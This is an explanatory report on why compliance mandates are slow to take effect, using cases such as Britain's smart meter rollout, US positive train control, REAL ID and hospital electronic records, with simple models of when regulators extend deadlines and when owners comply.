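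London charges for the use of old vehicles instead. Its low emission zone opened in February 2008 and covers most of the city. A heavy lorry that did not meet the emissions standard could still enter, but its operator had to pay £200 a day. Occasional visitors could therefore keep their old lorries, while a company that entered on 250 days a year would pay £50,000 and have a strong reason to replace its lorry. California also makes allowance for occasional use by exempting trucks that travel less than 1,000 miles a year in the state, but other owners cannot pay to keep using an old engine.

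### Construction equipment

California adopted a separate rule for bulldozers, excavators and other off-road diesel equipment in 2008. CARB reported 911 inspections and 98 citations for 2021, which implies that about 89 percent of the machines complied. Elsewhere in the same report, it puts compliance at 83 percent and says the rate had been fairly steady for seven years. Truck compliance rose sharply over much of that period.

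CARB says that many violations involve missing reports, especially from small fleets, and that some owners do not know about the rule. The machines are also harder to track because they move from site to site.

Compliance among the refrigeration units that cool food in trucks and containers varied widely by place of inspection. All the units inspected at ports and rail yards over three years complied, compared with about 51 percent of units on trucks inspected elsewhere. CARB attributes the high rate at ports to large shipping companies that can afford new equipment. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because roadside inspectors can often spot a non-compliant unit from a distance and choose to check it. Most roadside citations were for problems like missing labels and reports, not excess pollution.

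## Why did smart meter rollouts miss their national targets?

Great Britain made energy suppliers responsible for replacing their customers' gas and electricity meters, but let customers decline. California, by contrast, made truck owners responsible for cleaning up their own engines and could refuse to register a truck that did not comply. The British government's first target was to finish in 2019, but in June 2026, 28 percent of the meters in homes and small businesses were still not smart.

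### What an installation needs

An ordinary meter shows a running total that someone has to read. A smart meter records how much energy a home uses in each half-hour and sends the readings to the supplier. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, the supplier can also send the meter instructions to update a tariff or change how a customer pays. Half-hourly readings also let suppliers charge less when electricity is plentiful, which matters more as countries build wind and solar power.

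A British home with gas and electricity needs a smart meter for each, a display that shows what the household is spending, and a communications hub. The hub links these devices by short-range radio and connects them to a national data network. The gas meter has no mains power, so it runs on a battery that has to last as long as the meter. To save power, it exchanges messages only once every 30 minutes.

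A technician has to visit each home, and the household has to agree to the visit and let the technician in. The installation works fully only if the radio signal reaches every device and the hub can connect to the national network.

### Great Britain's changing deadline

The UK government announced in 2008 that it would make suppliers install smart meters. The table shows what it decided afterwards, using *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, and later government figures.

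| Year | Decision or proposal | Share of meters that were smart |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Aim to finish in 2019 | – |
| 2012 | Suppliers must take "all reasonable steps" to finish by the end of 2019 | 1 percent |
| 2013 | Deadline moves to the end of 2020 | 2 percent |
| 2019 | Proposal for 85 percent by the end of 2024 | 37 percent |
| 2020 | Government withdraws that proposal because of the pandemic | 42 percent |
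| 2022 | Suppliers get binding annual targets until the end of 2025 | 55 percent |
| 2023 | Proposal for 80 percent of homes and 73 percent of small businesses by the end of 2025 | 57 percent (March) |
| 2026 | Suppliers must take all reasonable steps to finish in homes by the end of 2030 | 72 percent (June) |

The government also extended the 2020 deadline to the end of 2021 because installers could not enter homes during the first lockdown, though the rollout was already far behind by then. Large suppliers installed 142,592 meters in homes from April to June 2020, compared with more than a million in the same months of 2019.

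The original legal duty was hard to enforce. It required suppliers to take "all reasonable steps" to reach 100 percent installation, so a supplier could fall short and still comply. Neither the government nor Ofgem, the energy regulator, gave a fixed definition of "all reasonable steps", and Ofgem planned to judge compliance only after the deadline had passed.

Suppliers missed even the reduced targets. They collectively had to reach at least 74.5 percent coverage by the end of 2025, according to the UK government's *Smart metering policy framework post 2025 impact assessment*. The government's *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2026) shows they reached 71 percent. The separate target for small businesses was 68.7 percent, and coverage was still 67 percent in June 2026.

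The rollout is now nearly seven years past its first deadline, and compliance is still below 90 percent almost 14 years after the legal duty began.

### Meters that stopped being smart

Much of the early delay came from an attempt to speed up the rollout. The National Audit Office's *Rolling out smart meters* (2018) describes how in 2012 the government encouraged suppliers to install first-generation meters before the national data network existed. Each supplier set up its own communications system, so when a customer switched, the new supplier often couldn't communicate with the meter, which then worked only as an ordinary meter. About 70 percent of first-generation meters had this fault, so a customer might have to choose between a cheaper tariff and a working smart meter.

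The government expected this stage to be short, with the national network opening by June 2014 and suppliers switching to second-generation meters, which any supplier could operate. But it took longer than planned to choose a company to build the network, the specifications grew more complicated, and testing revealed defects. The network opened in November 2016, and suppliers installed the first second-generation meter in July 2017.

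While they waited, suppliers installed 12.5 million first-generation meters instead of the 5.4 million in the government's plan. The government set a date after which these would no longer count towards suppliers' obligations, then postponed it four times. Officials defended the 2020 deadline for the whole rollout, arguing that suppliers would otherwise underinvest and keep asking for more time. The National Audit Office replied that the deadline raised the risk of installing technology before its defects were fixed.

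The remedy was to move the old meters onto the national network, which the government wanted done by the end of 2022. By May 2023 suppliers and the network company had moved 11 million. Around four million remained, and the company had warned that it might be unable to move more than 500,000 of them.

### Weak signals and unwilling households

In 2018 the available equipment could connect meters to displays in at most 70 percent of premises. Thick walls blocked the signal in some homes, and in blocks of flats the meters could be too far from the displays. New hubs had raised the figure to 96.5 percent by 2023, and the government expected longer-range equipment to take it above 99 percent.

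Actual installations were much less even. In March 2023, 69 percent of electricity meters in Chesterfield were smart, compared with 43 percent in London and 5 percent in the Isles of Scilly. Remote islands had few installers and poor connections to the network. In London, installers were hard to hire and struggled to park. Many residents there were also private tenants, who may not know they can have a smart meter or may not want to ask their landlord.

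In 2022, the first year of binding targets, 13 large suppliers installed 3.7 million meters against a combined target of nearly 5 million. Only one met its targets for both gas and electricity. The suppliers blamed falling demand and a shortage of installers. The number of installers had dropped by more than 1,000 since March 2020, to under 6,000, and suppliers that trained new ones often lost them to competitors. When a supplier used its own staff, installing a gas and an electricity meter together cost an average of £256 in 2021, compared with a forecast of £173.

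The government and Ofgem blamed the suppliers, since some had done much better than others. Suppliers achieved between 48 and 110 percent of their electricity targets, a range too wide for a shared shortage of installers to explain by itself. But the one company that met both its targets made only 0.6 percent of the large suppliers' installations, so its success is weak evidence of what a company the size of British Gas could have done.

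Suppliers and the government also drew different conclusions from the same survey of people without smart meters. Suppliers pointed to the 41 percent who had concerns about the meters, and the government to the 37 percent who would seek or accept one within six months. The government's figure probably overstates demand. In 2018, 48 percent of consumers said they wanted a smart meter in the next six months, but suppliers found that even willing customers often treated getting one as a low priority.

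### Three million meters in traditional mode

A smart meter that can't send readings is in "traditional mode", and someone has to read it by hand. The UK government's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) counts 3.1 million such meters, almost as many as at the end of 2022. If they are not counted as smart, the share of meters that are smart falls from 72 to 67 percent. Some have communication faults, and others are in new buildings where nobody has finished setting them up.

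The annual targets gave suppliers an incentive to install new meters but not to repair old ones. Suppliers had a separate duty to take all reasonable steps to keep meters in smart mode, and the government said this removed any reason to neglect repairs. But some of those involved in the rollout told the National Audit Office that the headline target was a much stronger incentive.

Differences between suppliers suggest that many of the faults can be fixed. Ofgem's *Smart meter performance* shows that British Gas raised its share of smart meters in smart mode from 83.7 percent in June 2024 to 91.7 percent two years later. At E, a smaller supplier, the share was 98.1 percent. Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, estimates that 1.2 million households with smart meters have not received accurate bills as expected since installation. It also reports that smart meter problems were the most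 common reason for complaints to suppliers in 2026.

Installers will also need to revisit many working meters, because their hubs use 2G or 3G mobile networks that will close by the end of 2033. Large suppliers have carried out about a million home installations a quarter since 2022, but the share that replace meters that were already smart rose from 14 percent in early 2022 to 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Some of those meters have reached the end of their working lives, and others need newer communications equipment.

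### The rules to 2030

In June 2023 Ofgem was discussing enforcement with most of the large suppliers that had missed their 2022 targets. The government has since made the duties more specific. The UK government's *Smart Metering Policy Framework* (2026), published in March, sets out these decisions:

- Suppliers must take all reasonable steps to install smart meters in all remaining homes by the end of 2030.
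- They must take all reasonable steps to get a meter in traditional mode working again within 90 days of learning about the fault.
- They must take all reasonable steps to replace equipment before the network it uses closes.
- They must send Ofgem a yearly plan covering new installations, repairs and replacements.

From January 2027, the yearly milestones for new installations and early replacements will be binding, without the margin that previous targets allowed. They may be less strict in practice, since the government expects Ofgem to consider a supplier's overall performance.

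Households can still decline a smart meter, but the UK government's *Non-domestic smart meter rollout post-2025* proposes more pressure on small businesses. From January 2027, they would have to have or accept a smart or advanced meter (a similar device that some businesses use) before signing a new fixed-term energy contract.

Suppliers look more likely to finish by 2030 if only electricity meters are counted. pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026) calculates that large suppliers could replace the remaining 7.8 million traditional electricity meters in homes by adding about 1.5 million smart ones a year, roughly their pace in 2025. But homes have nearly as many traditional gas meters. To replace all 15 million by the end of 2030, suppliers would need to make about 830,000 new installations a quarter. They made 503,000 in the second quarter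 of 2026, along with 564,000 replacements.

If new installations continue at that pace, smart meters will make up 90 percent of all meters by about spring 2031, more than 18 years after the legal duty began.

### The European Union's 80 percent

European Union legislation called for 80 percent of consumers to have smart electricity meters by 2020, but set no deadline for gas meters. The 80 percent target did not apply to every member state, because a country could opt out if it found that the costs would exceed the benefits. By 2014 Belgium, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Portugal had decided against a rollout, while Germany, Latvia and Slovakia had chosen to cover only some consumers.

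In its 2018 report, the National Audit Office compared how countries had organised their rollouts. The table adds newer results for Britain and Germany. The German regulator's figures come from pv magazine Deutschland's *Smart-Meter-Rollout* (2026).

| Country | Who installs | Can households refuse? | Planned coverage | Result for electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Network companies | No | General | At least 95 percent of homes in five years |
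| Sweden | Network companies | No | General | At least 95 percent in seven years |
| Italy | Network companies | At first, but not later | General | At least 95 percent, in about five years for each company |
| Germany | Network companies and other meter operators | No | Selective | 5.9 percent of all metering points in June 2026 |
| Great Britain | Energy suppliers | Yes | General | 75 percent of homes in June 2026 |

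### Did Britain choose the wrong installer?

Britain made energy suppliers responsible for installing smart meters. Every other EU country that had decided on a rollout gave the work to network companies, which own the local cables and, in most countries, the meters. A network company can send one team to replace all the meters on a street of 100 homes. In Britain, the residents of that street might buy their energy from ten different suppliers, each of which has to arrange its own visits. Britain had 72 suppliers in 2018, and competition law limited how far they could coordinate.

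Making suppliers responsible for meters also helped cause the switching fault in first-generation meters. If a network company operates the meter, a customer can change supplier without changing who communicates with it. British officials considered this model in 2009 but rejected it, partly because changing the rules on who was responsible for meters would take time. They also thought suppliers had a closer relationship with customers. The time they saved was probably not worth the years lost to the switching fault and the late data network.

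But Germany gave the job to network companies and has still been slow. Its government found that smart meters were worthwhile only in homes using at least 6,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and made them compulsory only there. Judging by current figures, compulsory cases make up at most 23 percent of German metering points, so even full compliance would leave the country far below 80 percent. Germany also started late. In 2018, 15 years after Sweden had begun, the National Audit Office still described the German rollout as yet to come. Neither the narrow mandate nor the late start fully excuses the result, since only 26.1 percent of the compulsory cases had a smart meter in June 2026. Large German meter operators have progressed faster than small ones, so the size of the installer may matter as well as its type.

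Cost-benefit findings do little to explain Britain's delay, because its government consistently expected the benefits to society to exceed the costs. In 2019 it forecast benefits of £19.5 billion and costs of £13.5 billion between 2013 and 2034. The forecasts did affect the rollout's design, because much of the benefit was supposed to come from households using less energy. Britain therefore included gas meters and required suppliers to offer displays, both of which made installations more complicated. Ireland was the only other EU country to require a display.

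A late start is also a poor explanation for Britain's delay. British suppliers began installing first-generation meters in large numbers in late 2012, and Finland, Sweden and Italy each finished within about seven years of starting.

The effect of who installed the meters is harder to separate from the effect of household consent. Britain was the only country to rely on suppliers for installation, and one of only two where households could still refuse a meter in 2018. The other was the Netherlands, where network companies installed the meters. A British network company would have avoided the switching fault and could have worked through whole streets, but it would still have needed permission to enter each home.

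## Why do regulators keep extending deadlines?

When a deadline arrives, extending it is often sensible because enforcing it would hurt the public more than another delay. But owners who expect an extension have less reason to prepare, which makes the extension more likely. American railroads took 12 years to install a safety system that can override the driver, five years longer than Congress first allowed. Some of that delay was unavoidable, so their case is a good test of when an extension is justified.

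### How positive train control stops a train

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train that is about to hit another train, exceed a speed limit, enter a work zone or run through a switch set the wrong way. The law specified these results and left the design to the railroads. Most of them chose a satellite-based system called I-ETMS, whose components GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) describes. In outline, it works like this:

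1. A GPS receiver on the locomotive finds the train's position, and an onboard computer looks it up in a database of the track.
2. Radio units beside the track report the state of signals and switches, and a central server sends speed limits and the point to which the train may travel.
3. The computer calculates how much distance the train needs to stop.
4. If the train is running out of distance, the computer warns the engineer, as Americans call the driver.
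5. If the engineer does not respond, the computer applies the brakes.

The third step is harder than it sounds. A train that travels at speed v and slows at a steady rate a needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. A freight train moving at 50 miles an hour and losing a quarter of a mile per hour each second takes 200 seconds to stop and covers about 1.4 miles. The real figure also depends on the train's weight, the slope and the state of the brakes. If the computer brakes too late the train crashes, and if it brakes too early, trains lose time all over the network.

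### Seven years that became twelve

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had probably been texting. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which became law five weeks later, required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or gases poisonous to inhale.

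American railroads had little commercial reason to hurry to install positive train control (PTC). The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) puts the total cost at about $14 billion, nearly as much as the railroads invest in a year. In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, expected annual safety benefits of only $90 million, against $850 million a year for maintenance alone. Most people who die on American railroads are trespassers or motorists at crossings, whom PTC does not protect.

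The FRA warned as early as August 2012 that most railroads would probably miss the deadline, according to the House Transportation Committee (2018). Congress considered bills that year to allow more time, but passed none of them. By September 2015, GAO had found that 20 of the 29 railroads it interviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and another three had no estimate.

METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reports that freight and passenger railroads then told Congress that without an extension they would probably have to stop trains on major routes. On 29 October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018. A railroad could get up to two more years if it had installed all its equipment, obtained its radio frequencies and made enough progress with testing.

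| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Railroads had fully or partly equipped 2,623 freight locomotives, about 11 percent |
| End of 2014 | They had fully or partly equipped 13,110, about 57 percent |
| June 2018 | PTC worked on 93 percent of freight locomotives and was in operation on 66 percent of the required freight route miles |
| December 2020 | PTC was in operation on all 57,536 required route miles |

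The gap between locomotives and routes in 2018 came mostly from testing. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation page on the conditions for the second extension, only four railroads had reported finishing. The rest met the final deadline, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2020) announced full operation two days before it. The total delay was five years. The law originally covered about 70,000 miles of track, but the FRA let companies leave out lines that no longer carried passengers or poisonous gases, so the railroads also had less to do than Congress first intended.

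People died in crashes while the railroads were still installing PTC. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a Philadelphia curve at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit, and derailed, killing eight. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that PTC would have prevented the accident. That crash came before the original deadline, but two others came during the extension. A train derailed near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, and another hit a parked freight train in South Carolina two months later. PTC was being installed in both places but was not yet working. If the railroads had met the 2015 deadline, PTC would probably have prevented both crashes.

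### What held the railroads up

When the law passed, nobody sold a complete PTC system of the kind most railroads needed. Some parts existed, but no company had designed or tested them to work with more than 20 other parts. The central server was the most troublesome part. Railroads had expected a final version in 2014, but the supplier was still testing it in late 2015. Four of the five railroads that expected to meet the deadline on their own tracks were using systems other than I-ETMS.

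Only two companies made the servers, two made the onboard computers and three made the trackside equipment. These suppliers served their largest customers first. One small railroad could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad stepped in. A commuter railroad said some of its costs had tripled.

The systems also had to be interoperable, so that one company's locomotives could respond to another's signals. American railroads often run trains on each other's track, and one large freight company had to assess 260 tenants, the railroads that used its track. A tenant could not use PTC until the owner had equipped the track, and an owner that finished before its tenants still had to let their unequipped trains through.

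Two radio problems delayed the railroads. In April 2015 more than half of commuter railroads still lacked the frequencies they needed. The large freight railroads had bought frequencies together, but they had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the environmental and historic reviews that federal law requires. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission asked them to stop building until it had worked out a faster review. The railroads said this delayed them by at least a year.

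The Federal Railroad Administration was itself a bottleneck because it had to approve a safety plan for each system, and some plans were more than 5,000 pages long. The agency spent about seven months on the first one and had 13 staff to give railroads technical support.

Funding was a problem mainly for smaller operators. Five of the 13 commuter railroads in GAO's sample said they were short of money and thought repairs, such as those to bridges, should come before positive train control (PTC). Federal grants and loans for PTC eventually reached about $3.4 billion.

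### The deadline as a game

Most of these obstacles were real, but they do not explain why Congress let the deadline come so close before moving it, or why companies expected it to move. A simple model of each side's choices helps explain both.

Suppose a regulator tells 100 railroads of equal size to fit a device by the end of the year. Let u be the share that are not ready. If the regulator enforces the deadline, those railroads stop running, and the public loses H × u. If it extends the deadline by a year, the public loses D, the harm from accidents that the device would have prevented. The regulator extends if

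$$H \times u > D$$

With H at $10 billion and D at $2 billion, it extends whenever more than 20 percent of railroads are unready.

Each railroad has to decide earlier, without knowing what the others will do. Being ready on time costs c more than waiting would, and a railroad that is unready when the regulator enforces loses P. If q is the chance of enforcement, getting ready pays when

$$q \times P > c$$

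If preparing for a deadline costs a railroad $10 million and the penalty for missing it is $40 million, the railroad will prepare only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 25 percent.

| What railroads expect | Share not ready | Public cost of enforcing | Public cost of extending | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 0 percent | None | $2 billion | Enforce |
| Extension | 100 percent | $10 billion | $2 billion | Extend |

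Either outcome, enforcement or extension, persists once everyone expects it. If everyone expects enforcement, a single holdout leaves only 1 percent unready, so the regulator enforces at a cost of $100 million, and the holdout loses $40 million to save $10 million. If everyone expects an extension, a railroad that prepares alone spends $10 million and gains nothing, because the other 99 get their extension anyway. The railroads face the same choice the following year, and the past extension gives them more reason to expect another.

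A regulator can stop the cycle of extensions if it looks far enough ahead. Enforcing a deadline against 100 unready railroads does as much harm as five years of delay, so it is worth doing if the alternative is more than five further extensions. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may still prefer to extend, which could help explain why South Africa's ministers kept postponing the end of analogue television.

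The same condition can also justify an earlier deadline. If D rises because delay has become more dangerous, a regulator may bring the date forward.

On cost, there was a strong case for extending the PTC deadline. The FRA estimated the safety benefits at $90 million a year, which is a rough value for D. Railroads were investing about $15 billion a year, or $41 million a day, so a national halt of even a few days would almost certainly have cost the economy more than $90 million. By warning of a halt, the companies also made enforcement look as costly as possible. The FRA had milder options, such as a $25,000 fine for wilfully failing to finish a section of track, although some railroads also worried about their liability if an unequipped train crashed.

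The model leaves out railroads that cannot comply. Suppose 30 of the 100 cannot buy the device at any price. Enforcing the deadline would cost at least $3 billion, so the regulator will extend it, and the other 70 can wait as well. If the regulator gave extra time only to the 30, the others would no longer have that reason to wait.

GAO recommended case-by-case extensions in 2013, but the railroads disagreed about them. Of the 27 that told GAO they wanted more time, 14 wanted the same extension for everyone and nine wanted individual ones. Supporters of a common date said separate dates would make it harder to connect their systems. One large freight railroad also feared that the first railroad to finish would lose capacity to early faults while its competitors ran normally. Some railroads that preferred individual extensions thought a general one would let slower companies put off the work.

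### REAL ID: seventeen years late

The REAL ID Act of May 2005 set federal security standards for state driving licences. From May 2008, federal officers were supposed to refuse licences that did not meet those standards as identification for domestic flights. The federal government could not simply order states to change their licences, so it relied on the inconvenience to residents to put pressure on the states. Several states passed laws refusing to take part.

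The Department of Homeland Security published its detailed rules in January 2008, less than four months before the deadline, and gave states more time. After further postponements, the date for air travellers was October 2020 when the pandemic began. The department moved it to October 2021, then to May 2023 and finally to 7 May 2025. When it announced the move to 2023, only 43 percent of state licences and identity cards met the standard. Enforcing the rule would have stopped many travellers with neither a compliant card nor a passport from flying, and after years of postponements people had little reason to get a new card.

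In 2025 the government kept to the date but softened the penalty. About four in five passengers already carried acceptable identification, and most of the rest could still fly after extra checks. Since February 2026, passengers without acceptable identification have had to pay $45 for an identity check. In the terms of the game, the government reduced H enough to make enforcement practical. But it also reduced P, the penalty for being unready, so some people may never change their licence.

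### The car standards that came before the technology

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by about 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 1976. Equitable Growth (2016) calls it probably the most famous American example of "technology-forcing" legislation, which sets a standard that no existing technology can meet. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) also treats the standards as technology-forcing.

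Congress allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the emissions standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them, a provision Vinsel calls a safety valve in *Establishing the State of the Art*. To decide, the EPA needed to know what was possible, but the companies that knew the most also had the most to gain from a delay. A legal settlement had also barred those companies since 1969 from sharing research on emissions controls.

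In 1972 the EPA refused to suspend the 1975 car emission standards for a year. A court sent the decision back, and in 1973 the agency granted the extra year but set weaker interim standards for 1975, with stricter ones in California. The interim standards were still strict enough that most American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 models. Lead ruins a converter, so the government also had to require unleaded petrol in these cars. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates those rules to 1974.

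In 1977 Congress delayed the standards again, moving the full hydrocarbon standard to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide standard to 1981, five and six years after the original date. It also relaxed the goal for nitrogen oxides. Yet the law succeeded in its main purpose. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970, and gives much of the credit to the converter.

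### How often agencies miss their own deadlines

Before a mandate can bind firms, an agency often has to write the detailed rules, and Congress may set a deadline for that too. If the agency is late, firms have less time to comply unless their own deadline also moves. The FRA published its first PTC rule in January 2010, 15 months after the law passed, and took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans.

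*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines make agencies act faster, but that the effect is "modest". Agencies under a deadline are also more likely to issue an interim final rule, which skips the usual step of taking public comments first, so acting faster can lower the quality of the rule.

*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) provides the most direct count. Atherley collected more than 4,320 deadlines that applied to 58 federal agencies between 1995 and 2014, nearly 2,700 of which had usable compliance information. Agencies missed more than 1,400 and met between 46 and 51 percent, depending on which deadlines he counted. The true compliance rate may be lower, because he gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when dates were vague.

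Agencies met nearly 80 percent of deadlines set by courts. Atherley attributes the difference partly to enforcement, since Congress cannot in practice sue an agency that ignores it. Private parties sometimes can, but Sylvester (2024) explains that judges disagree about how to respond to a missed statutory deadline. Some order the agency to act whenever it misses one, while others treat the missed date as one factor among several. Agencies probably also meet more court deadlines because courts usually set them after the agency is already late, when some of the work may be done and the remaining time is easier to estimate.

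Many of Congress's deadlines are also too early. Atherley found that a surprising number required action within two years, although agencies take an average of 500 to 600 days just to finalise a rule after proposing it. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, which examines rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012, treats delay as a choice managers make when staff and political support are limited. Agencies never issue some of the required rules.

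These studies suggest that when a mandate depends on an agency's rules, it has about an even chance of starting late. They measure deadlines for agencies, so they can't show how often deadlines for firms move.

### Which extensions are justified?

The best argument for extending a deadline is that the original date was a guess about technology that did not yet exist. Enforcing such a date can be dangerous as well as expensive. Railroads testing PTC found thousands of defects in one system and had to suspend trials on trains in service because of two serious faults in the onboard software. After a 2011 collision in China killed 40 passengers, investigators found that the train control system had not been tested enough. In Spain, an operator switched off a faulty system on a train that later derailed at high speed, killing 79 people.

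An extension is easier to justify if owners keep working towards the original date. Railroads equipped more than 10,000 freight locomotives between 2011 and the end of 2014, when they could not be sure of getting more time. Several also told GAO that an extension would not change their plans, although they had an obvious interest in saying so. This suggests that they were mostly struggling with the technology.

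It also matters whether anyone has managed to comply. When California gave truck owners more time, filters were already on sale and most owners had met the requirements, so the extra time mainly helped those who had waited or could not borrow the money. The carmakers' case was less clear. In 1972 Honda demonstrated a small engine that met the 1975 standards without a converter, but American companies argued that it would not work in their larger cars.

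The terms of an extension can discourage stalling even if the regulator cannot tell who is stalling and who is struggling. Congress gave railroads their last two years only if they had bought and installed the equipment by the end of 2018. By then they had spent most of the money, so further delay saved them little. The REAL ID postponements, by contrast, mostly set a new date without requiring travellers to do anything before it.

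Regulators can also require a cheaper safeguard in the meantime. After a speeding train derailed in New York in 2013, killing four people, the FRA ordered the railroad to add speed control to its existing signals. Until it did, a second crew member had to join the engineer at certain places. In 2014 and 2015 the Department of Transportation asked Congress for the power to require such safeguards on lines still waiting for PTC.

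## Which policy tools bring in the last holdouts?

Even when everyone expects a deadline to hold, an owner will comply only if refusing would leave them worse off. Governments can make compliance easier or the consequences of refusal more severe, but a change that persuades one holdout may not persuade another.

### An owner's decision

Complying makes financial sense when

$$C - S < P + L + U + B$$

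C is the cost of complying and S is any subsidy. P is the expected penalty, or the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. L is the expected liability for accidents or fraud, and U is the value of the use an owner would lose at a cutoff. B is the private benefit of the new equipment, such as lower running costs, and is negative if the old equipment suits the owner better.

- A subsidy raises S.
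- Fines and inspections raise P.
- A liability shift raises L.
- A hard cutoff raises U, as does a registration block like the one California used on trucks.
- A procurement rule raises B for firms that want to sell to the government. It can also lower C for everyone if more suppliers enter the market.
- Publicity changes none of these terms, but it changes what owners believe about them.

Suppose a baker has to replace an old oven with one that costs $8,000 and will save $2,000 in gas. A baker who keeps the old oven has a one-in-five chance of a $20,000 fine, so P is $4,000, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident with damages of $300,000, so L is $3,000. With no cutoff, the right side comes to $9,000, and a typical baker buys the new oven.

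**A baker who cannot pay** may agree with these sums but have only $3,000 and no bank willing to lend her more. She can buy the oven only if C − S is also no more than the money she can raise. A $5,000 grant or loan would let her buy it, while paying a bigger fine would leave her with even less to spend on it.

A baker who has never heard of the rule sees only a $2,000 saving on an $8,000 oven. Doubling the fine or offering a subsidy has no effect on him if he doesn't know about either. A visit from an inspector could tell him about the other $7,000 in fines and subsidies.

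**A baker who gains from not complying** might have an old oven that bakes faster than a new one, and the extra speed might be worth $15,000 to him over the old oven's remaining life. B is then −$13,000 and the right side is −$6,000, so he would refuse even a free oven. He will buy one only if the expected penalty exceeds $18,000. With a $20,000 fine, inspectors would have to catch more than nine in ten such bakers. If they still caught only one in five, the fine would have to exceed $90,000.

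### The value of waiting

Owners can also comply later. If W is the net gain an owner expects from putting off the decision, complying now makes sense only when

$$C - S + W < P + L + U + B$$

The typical baker gains $1,000 by buying now. Suppose she expects the price to fall by $1,500 next year, while a year's delay would cost her $400 in gas and expected fines and damages. She would then gain $2,100 by buying next year. This gain is W, which raises the left side to $10,100, so she waits.

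Doubt about the deadline has a similar effect. If parliament drops the rule after she buys, she will have spent $8,000 on an oven that saves her $2,000, a loss of $6,000. A one-in-four chance of that loss costs her $1,500 on average, again more than the cost of a year's delay.

A government can reduce W by keeping its deadlines, or by offering a subsidy that shrinks each year.

### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

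In the United States, the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of February 2009 offered hospitals a shrinking subsidy to replace paper records and later penalised those that had not, though it did not ban paper. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes the terms. From 2011, hospitals could claim payments through Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes for older people and people on low incomes. To qualify, a hospital had to have a certified system and make "meaningful use" of it, for example by entering medication orders on a computer.

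The payments shrank each year for four years, and hospitals that started in 2014 or later received less from Medicare. From October 2014, Medicare also gave smaller annual payment increases to hospitals that still did not meet the standard.

The law covered only short-term acute-care hospitals, so Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha could compare hospitals that could claim the money with those that could not. The table uses their results from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) and the dates in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

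| Hospitals | Yearly rise in adoption, 2008–2010 | Yearly rise, 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,268 eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 points |
| 851 ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |

The law added 7.8 percentage points a year to adoption at eligible hospitals, assuming adoption there would otherwise have sped up as much as it did at ineligible ones.

That is a substantial assumption. Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged that the ineligible hospitals treated different patients, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *What new research says about which federal financial incentives produce health system*. The ineligible hospitals had also barely begun to adopt electronic records, while 15 percent of eligible hospitals had them by 2010. Adoption usually speeds up after a slow start, so some of the eligible hospitals' faster growth might have happened without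 the payments. The study also can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the rest of the law, which included $657 million for 62 regional support centres, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*.

Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect by comparing eligible hospitals with one another. Payments depended on a hospital's number of patients and the share covered by Medicare and Medicaid, so some hospitals stood to gain more than others. Adoption at independent hospitals rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. They estimated that without the payments it would have reached 67 percent in 2011 and 77 percent in 2013, which means the law sped up adoption by only two years.

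Adler-Milstein and Jha's figures imply that, without the law, adoption at eligible hospitals would have risen by 6.4 percentage points a year and reached its 2015 level in about 2021, roughly six years later than it did.

Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter as soon as it signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, and their data end in 2011, before most of the payments and all of the penalties. Adler-Milstein and Jha used hospitals' survey answers through 2015. Dranove and colleagues compared hospitals that were more alike, but their estimate has a wide margin of error and is of little use for the later years, when the remaining holdouts had to decide.

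The cost per additional adopter is just as uncertain. Dranove and colleagues put it at $48 million, compared with at least $10 million for a typical system. The figure is high because the government also paid hospitals that already had electronic records or would have bought them anyway. Adler-Milstein and Jha's result implies that payments of $20.9 billion brought in about 1,660 additional adopters by 2015, at about $13 million each. Paying only the holdouts would have been cheaper, but unfair to hospitals that had adopted early. Californian truckers complained of similar unfairness when the state gave late compliers more time.

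More than 90 percent of hospitals had electronic records within a decade, according to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*. Small, rural and independent hospitals moved more slowly, partly because they lacked capital. Incentive payments came only after a hospital had a working system, so they were less useful to hospitals that couldn't afford to buy one.

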